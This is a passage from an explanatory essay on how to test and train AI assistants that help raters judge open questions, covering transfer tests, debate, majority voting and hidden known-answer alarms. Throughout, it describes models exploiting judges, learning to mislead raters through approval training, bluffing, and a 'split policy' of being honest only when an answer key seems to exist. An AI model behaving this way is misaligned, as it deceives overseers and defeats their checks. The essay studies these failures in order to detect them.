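Researchers can also withhold a whole category of questions from training, as Christiano proposed for questions about tone, and test whether the assistance still helps on those questions. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare such tests to wind tunnels, where engineers learn about an aircraft part under conditions that only partly resemble flight. Developers could likewise predict how a model will perform in hard-to-measure areas from how it handles loosely similar shifts between training and test questions.

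The researchers built 69 transfer tests in eight categories. For each test, they trained a reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. The model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. Some early results looked excellent. A 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, trained only on Python programming, picked the better response to questions about American history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

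Clymer and colleagues found that this result was misleading. They wrote test questions to check whether a model had learned to follow instructions or something else. In one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed when the question offered a bribe like this. They typically favored the response that was more predictable to a language model, which in ordinary tests is usually also the better response. The most effective remedies used the models' internal representations, but still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest jumps.

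So a test of transfer between very different subjects can be easy to pass if the same shortcut works in both. For assisted judging, a held-out category should contain many questions whose plausible answer is wrong. Otherwise, an assistant that merely argues for plausible answers will pass.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to interpret poor results. Let *S* be a model's accuracy on the new category after training on the old one, *Z* its accuracy without training, and *T* its accuracy when researchers train it on the new category too. They call *S*/*T* elicitation, which is roughly the share of the model's ability on the new category that it actually uses. They also calculate (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, which counts only the improvement due to training. If *S* is 60%, a *T* of 62% suggests that the model can't do much better, while a *T* of 90% suggests that it can but the training didn't transfer.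 *T* may somewhat overstate what the model could already do, because training on the new category can also teach it new facts and skills.

### Why more questions can't replace more categories

Suppose assisted raters average 75% accuracy across many categories, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from one category to the next. If a team tests *K* categories with *n* questions in each, the standard error of its estimate of that average is

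√(10²/K + 43²/(Kn)),

where 43 is roughly the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a single verdict that is right 75% of the time. With one category and 10,000 questions, the standard error is 10.0 points. With five categories and 200 questions in each, it is 4.7 points, although the team has used a tenth as many questions. More questions shrink only the second term, and with 10,000 of them that term is already negligible.

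Testing on a single category also can't show how much accuracy varies between categories. Suppose five categories gave accuracies of 84%, 79%, 76%, 70% and 52%. The average is about 72%, but anyone planning to use the assistant on open questions should care more about the 52% and what caused it.

Open questions probably aren't just one more category drawn from the same collection, as the formula assumes, because people have tried and failed to settle them. A team can partly allow for this by testing jumps to steadily harder questions. The critic that Xi and colleagues trained helped a great deal with simple arithmetic but hardly at all with university-level problems. That decline is a reason to expect worse results on research questions, and adding thousands of arithmetic problems would not have revealed it.

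### Questions that were open when training ended

Researchers can test transfer on questions that were open when the assistant's training data ended but have since been answered. Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests of this kind. In one, researchers give an AI agent the documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project up to some point, then compare how it continues the project with how people did. In another, non-experts try to solve a problem that specialists have since solved, with help from AI agents. Researchers could also train agents on several different proxies and see which proxy leads to the best performance on the finished research. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more completed research to test them on, but they are weaker.

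Unlike exams and sandwiching tasks, these questions look the same to the assistant as questions that are still open, provided that it can't search for the results and didn't learn them in later training. They should therefore expose an assistant that is honest only when it thinks someone has the answer. If an assistant's help stays honest on them, that is good evidence against this split policy.

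However, passing this test doesn't show that the assistant will stay honest and useful on unsettled questions, because the test includes only problems that someone solved within a few years. The published answers may also be wrong, as the consensus about the aether was, so developers shouldn't assume that the assistant is wrong when it disagrees with a recent finding.

Forecasts avoid leaked answers if the team records every verdict before the outcome is known. They also test confidence directly, but they are slow and noisy. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and the assistant's help moves the rater from 60% to the correct 70%. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The rater's average penalty falls from 0.22 to 0.21. On any one question, the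 help lowers the penalty by 0.07 if the event happens and raises it by 0.13 if it doesn't. The team would need about 340 independent forecasts for the average improvement to be twice its standard error.

Forecasts are often not independent. If fifty of them all depend on whether a central bank raises interest rates, they amount to far fewer than fifty tests. Bowkis and colleagues describe a test in which agents predict sets of correlated events, to see whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent. Failing this test would be especially worrying for open questions where the evidence comes from many papers with shared assumptions. But even a good forecasting record is only weak evidence of how an agent will perform on questions that later events won't settle.

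### Errors planted in open work

Researchers can create a question with a known answer inside an open one by planting an error. Someone who inserts a statistical mistake into a research proposal knows the mistake is there, even if nobody knows whether the proposal will succeed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest based on this idea. One team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, another team tries to find them with AI help, and the researchers record which kinds of error the second team misses.

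If the assistant misses an obvious planted error, or notices it but doesn't tell the rater, raters can't trust its help on that material. Success is harder to interpret. Suppose a team plants 50 errors in a set of papers, and assisted raters find 40 of them along with 16 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contained about 20 genuine errors, and the raters missed about 4. But the genuine errors had already survived the original researchers' checks, so they are probably harder to find, and the papers probably contained more than 20.

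AI systems may also make errors that a person would not think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They also point out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Planted-error tests are therefore most informative about familiar kinds of mistake.

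### An experiment that combines these tests

A workable experiment could train an assistant in two areas and test it in a third. In training, the assistant would practise helping across an information gap, using reading questions with a hidden passage, and across a capability gap, using contest mathematics. The test questions would ask whether a biology experiment supports its stated conclusion. Three biologists would independently judge 600 short reports and list the main evidence on each side. The team should keep the reports the biologists disagree on and analyse them separately, because dropping them would leave only the clearest cases.

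A separate group would hold the biologists' answers until every rater had given a verdict. Nobody could use them to improve the prompts or decide when to stop training. The raters would be people without training in biology, and they would get no feedback. Some would judge the reports alone, and the others would have one of four assistants, all built from the same model:

- an untrained assistant that only follows a prompt asking for honest help
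- an assistant trained on the reading and mathematics questions with the rater-accuracy reward
- an assistant trained on those same questions and rewarded whenever the rater agrees with it
- an assistant trained with the rater-accuracy reward on a separate set of biology reports, as an estimate of how good the help could be

Comparing the rater-accuracy assistant with the approval-trained one shows whether the answer key mattered or whether any practice in persuading raters would have had the same effect. The assistant trained on biology corresponds to *T* in Clymer and colleagues' method. They trained that model on at most 650 examples to limit how much it could learn that was new, and a similar limit would make sense here.

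The main measure would be how often raters agree with the biologists. If they agree 66% of the time when using the untrained assistant, 72% when using the rater-accuracy assistant and 78% when using the one trained on biology, half of the possible gain has transferred. With 600 verdicts for each assistant, a difference of 6 points is a little over two standard errors, so a much smaller experiment could easily miss it.

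To measure honesty, the team would check whether the assistant mentions the evidence that the biologists listed against its recommended verdict. The team would count an omission only if the same model, in a separate conversation, confirms that the evidence is real and important. A trained model might also falsely deny this, so the team should ask the untrained model the same questions.

Confidence should be checked in two ways. The first tests honesty: the probability the assistant expresses in its help should match the one it gives when asked directly. The second checks whether the rater's final probability matches how often the rater is right. A mismatch there could come from how the rater reads the help as well as from the help itself.

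The table shows how the team might interpret different results for the rater-accuracy assistant, compared with the untrained one.

| Raters' accuracy | Known counter-evidence left out | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | No more often | Useful and honest help transferred to biology |
| Higher | More often | The assistant became more persuasive and is usually right, but would do more harm when wrong |
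| About the same | Less often | Honesty transferred, but skill at helping raters did not |
| Lower | More often | The assistant carried over ways of persuading raters that are harmful in biology |

If even the assistant trained on biology does no better than the untrained one, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer, because either the model can't judge these reports or the raters can't use its help.

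A small addition would test for the split policy. In half of the conversations, the prompt would mention that biologists have already judged the report. The prompt would be true with or without this detail. If the assistant leaves out more counter-evidence when the prompt doesn't mention the biologists, its honesty depends partly on whether it expects someone to have the answer.

The team should then repeat the experiment twice with the areas swapped, once training on biology and mathematics and testing on reading, and once training on biology and reading and testing on mathematics. This gives three tests of transfer for little more expert work than one. The tests aren't fully independent, because any two of them share a training area. Adding a fourth area, such as law, would provide more information than adding another thousand biology reports.

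## Can assistants be trained on open questions directly?

Sandwiching, held-out categories and resolved forecasts test transfer to open questions only indirectly, because somebody can settle all the questions they use. Developers wouldn't have to rely on transfer if they could train assistants on open questions directly. That requires a label-free signal, a training reward that doesn't need an answer key. The rater's approval is one such signal, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, models trained on it learned to mislead people. Other label-free signals are designed to penalize mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer.

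### Training by debate

Debate is one of these signals, and Kenton and colleagues tested it in the main study that B-convince accompanied. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems, as the generator, and to attack the solutions, as the critic. The weaker, frozen judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so a solution that won six votes gave the generator a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

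Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the key. The gain is small, and the comparison with the key is based on a single training run.

After the peak, accuracy soon fell without a critic but held up through many more training steps with debate. For open questions, this difference matters more than the peak itself, because developers can find the peak only by checking answers against an answer key. Without one, they would probably train past the peak without noticing, so debate's practical advantage could be much larger than two percentage points.

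The judge's own accuracy explains part of the difference. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.52. If the generator learns to sound so convincing that the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 28 of the 30 wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.98, but the coefficient falls to 0.22. During training, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

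Debate needed a restriction to work this well. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then penalized critiques longer than a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without such a restriction, debate training will by default teach the critic to exploit the judge. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which would matter more for a research proposal than for a contest problem.

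The right restriction may be hard to find on open questions. When most solutions are correct, as they were here, a critic that nearly always wins must be exploiting the judge. But if most proposed answers to a hard research question are wrong, an honest critic should nearly always win too, so developers couldn't tell from the win rate alone whether to tighten the restriction.

More rounds of argument can partly make up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, it resisted exploitation much better if the generator could reply to the critique. Accuracy was then nearly as high as in debate with the normal judge, although the generator's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Other ways of helping the judge worked less well than giving it no help. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the generator learned to exploit it faster.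 Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment with easier problems, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

### What still has to transfer

A model trained by debate on open questions has practised on the kind of question it will face, so its behaviour doesn't have to carry over from mathematics. But developers still need evidence that the judge's votes favour true answers on those questions. That evidence comes from questions with known answers, so the reliability of debate has to carry over to open ones.

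Kenton and colleagues call transfer to subjects without verifiable answers the most critical question their work leaves open. They expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in those subjects. Their mathematics problems also had definite final answers, which many open questions lack, and the judge could try to work those answers out itself.

Another problem is that the generator, critic and judge may share errors. Suppose all three had been trained on physics books written in 1850. The critic couldn't identify the error in a solution that assumed the luminiferous aether, but it could easily argue against one that rejected the aether, and the judge would probably accept that argument. The reward would then favour the wrong answer. In the experiment, the generator and critic were the same model and the judge was a smaller, related one, so they may well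 have shared some mistakes, but the researchers didn't measure how many.

### A model's agreement with itself

Majority-vote training needs no judge. The model answers the same question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. If 9 of 16 answers give the same wrong result and 5 give the right one, the 9 earn a reward and the 5 earn nothing. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the model grows more confident in the wrong answer and so produces it even more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so they are most common where help is most needed.

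Even so, majority-vote training often works. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), a small model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems that it did not train on. After 20 training steps, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance.

Their explanation is that the model learns from many questions at once. Each update combines the effects of 256 questions, and a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of the mistakes therefore depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. If each of these mistakes pushed the model by one unit, their combined push would be 76 units if they all pushed the same way, but only about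 √76, or 8.7 units, if their directions were unrelated.

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the rewards from an answer key and compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction under the correct key. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. When they reversed a random 20% of the rewards, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share using a fixed rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the score was −0.13, meaning the update pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. Majority voting scored about 1 on all five models, so its mistakes on these mathematics problems were mostly unrelated to each other.

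This is better news for open questions than the feedback loop suggests, but it has two limits. First, training with the answer key still produced a better model. The majority answer was right on 74.7% of held-out problems before training, 84.5% after 20 steps with the key, and 77.2% after 20 steps with majority voting. Second, Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where a misconception affects many questions. For example, if ten safety papers rested on the same wrong theory, every question about them would push the model towards the same mistake.

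### Agreement between different models

A second model is more useful than a second answer from the same model only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

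Shared errors can make a vote worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have identified that answer from the votes.

The pattern also appears in forecasts, which are closer to open questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If three forecasts have errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by 67% when the errors are independent, but by only about 15% when their correlation is 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone produces a similar error in every forecast, but agreement among these models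 is still weak evidence that they are right.

If an assistant were rewarded for agreeing with a second model, it would get full reward for any error they shared and lose reward when it was right and the second model was wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed how this happens when one model's answers serve as the key for grading others. Less accurate models scored too high because some of their mistakes matched the grader's, while more accurate models scored too low because they lost credit wherever they were right and the grader was wrong. An assistant on open questions is usually the most capable model available, so it would often lose reward for correct answers in the same way.

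Disagreement between models may be more useful as a warning. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable the words in the first model's answer were. Given a right answer and a wrong one to general-knowledge exam questions, this score identified the wrong one 73% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. But for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the score did worse than guessing, which Gorbett and Jana attribute to shared gaps in knowledge. They didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one or use the score as a training reward. An assistant trained on it could simply learn to use wording that the second model rates as probable.

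### Consistency between related answers

Trainers can also ask several related questions and reward answers that are consistent with each other. If an assistant says a hypothesis is 80% likely to be true, it should give the negation 20%. If it says that drug A is safer than drug B and B is safer than drug C, it shouldn't recommend C as the safest. Christiano's proposal to reward plausible answers relies partly on checks like these.

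But consistent answers can still be wrong. A model trained on the physics of 1850 could give the aether a 95% chance of existing and a 5% chance of not existing, and answer every related question accordingly. When all parties share an error like this, rewarding consistency also rewards them for working out the error's implications carefully. An assistant that gives 50% to every yes-or-no question would also pass the check on negations, without helping anyone.

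The check is most reliable when the available material is enough to answer the question. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a model to verify claims against a document by breaking them into smaller questions. For claims without labels, it used the verdict the model reached most often in place of a label. The paper argues that this verdict tends to be correct when the document contains enough information to verify the claim. Open questions, by definition, lack such a document.

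### Critics for essays and research reports

The methods so far need answers that can match or contradict each other, but an essay has no final answer. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic for creative writing and long research reports. A small writing model produces a draft, the critic comments on it, and the writing model revises it. A much larger judge model then reads the draft, the comment and the revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The critic scores well only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on the comment, and that part of the draft improves.

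The trained critic's comments improved drafts more than revision alone did. Before any further training of the writer, its drafts scored 72.3 on a writing test. Revising without a comment raised the score to 73.3, revising with a comment meant for a different draft raised it to 72.9, and revising with the trained critic's comments raised it to 75.1. After three rounds in which the writer and critic trained in turn, the writer's first drafts scored 76.7. The research reports also covered 76.1% of a set of reference points, up from 71.9%, and contradicted slightly fewer of them. This is at least a partial check on content, though a model decided whether each point appeared.

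The researchers also tested whether the reward depended on which model was the judge. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, chose the same best comment out of four on 89.5% of prompts. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake. If the judge wrongly rates a claim in a report as false, the critic gets a high score for getting the writer to remove it. In a small blind test, people chose the better piece of writing without checking its facts. They preferred a writer trained with the critic's help on 42 of 50 prompts and the original writer on 3.

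This experiment also had a strong judge and a weak critic. For open questions, developers need a method that works when the assistant is more capable than the judge, a case that Kim, Khalifa and colleagues did not test.

### Mixing in known-answer questions

Developers could train on open questions with a reward that needs no answer key, and keep some known-answer questions in the mix. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 3,000 unlabelled ones. Simply adding the unlabelled problems, with a reward based on the model's confidence, raised average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over training on the labelled ones alone. Their own method did better by selecting which unlabelled problems to use. It tracks how often the model's answers match the key on labelled problems and the majority answer on unlabelled ones. It then trains on the unlabelled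 problems whose match rates rise and fall like those of the labelled problems.

This method reached 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method trained on 45,000 problems, so a few known answers helped more than a large number of extra questions. But the unlabelled problems were ordinary mathematics problems whose answers the researchers had withheld. On an open question, agreement may rise in the same way whether the model is approaching the right answer or a wrong one, so a familiar agreement curve is weaker evidence that the model is right.

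Known answers can also make training more stable. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that training on a judge model's scores alone can lead accuracy to drop suddenly while the reward stays high. Adding labelled problems kept training steady. If trainers can pay for more labels, it matters which questions they label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), favouring questions whose majority answer was wrong greatly reduced collapse, but trainers can identify those questions only if they already know the answers.

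Mixing the two kinds of reward could also produce the split policy, since accuracy is rewarded only on the known-answer questions. The mathematics experiments couldn't reveal this, because the model had no way to tell which problems had labels.

A team could instead keep known answers out of the reward and use them only to check whether training is making raters less accurate. Every few hundred steps, the team would measure raters' accuracy on a hidden set of known-answer questions and stop training if it fell. The set needs to be fairly large. If accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, the measured difference between two separate samples of 200 questions has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the team could easily miss the fall. With 2,000 questions in each sample, the standard error is 1.4 points.

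Such an alarm should work well against tricks that succeed on any question, such as impersonating the judge. These seem to carry over easily between problems, so one learned on open questions should soon appear on the hidden set too. The alarm is less reliable for mistakes that arise only on open questions, such as a shared false theory. It may also go off too late. Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest that bluffing becomes advantageous sooner on questions where honest attempts often fail, so an assistant could be bluffing on hard open questions while still scoring well on easier questions with known answers. And if the assistant can recognise the hidden questions, it may stay honest only on those. Resolved forecasts and open work with planted errors would make a better alarm than textbook problems, because they more closely resemble the questions the team cares about.

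| Approach | What it needs | What it can verify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A critic, a judge and limits on the critic | Whether an answer survives objections the judge can follow | The critic exploits the judge, or all three share an error |
| Majority vote | Many answers from one model | Whether the model usually gives the same answer | A misconception spreads across many questions |
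| Agreement between models | A second model that makes different mistakes | Whether the second model would expect the answer | Shared errors earn reward, and knowing better loses it |
| Consistency | Several related questions | Whether the answers could all be true together | A coherent false theory passes |
| Critic scored by a judge model | A judge that recognises real weaknesses | Whether the judge thinks the revision is better | The critic learns the judge's blind spots |
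| Known-answer questions in the mix | Some answers to questions that resemble the open ones | Accuracy on those questions | The assistant goes wrong only on the open ones |
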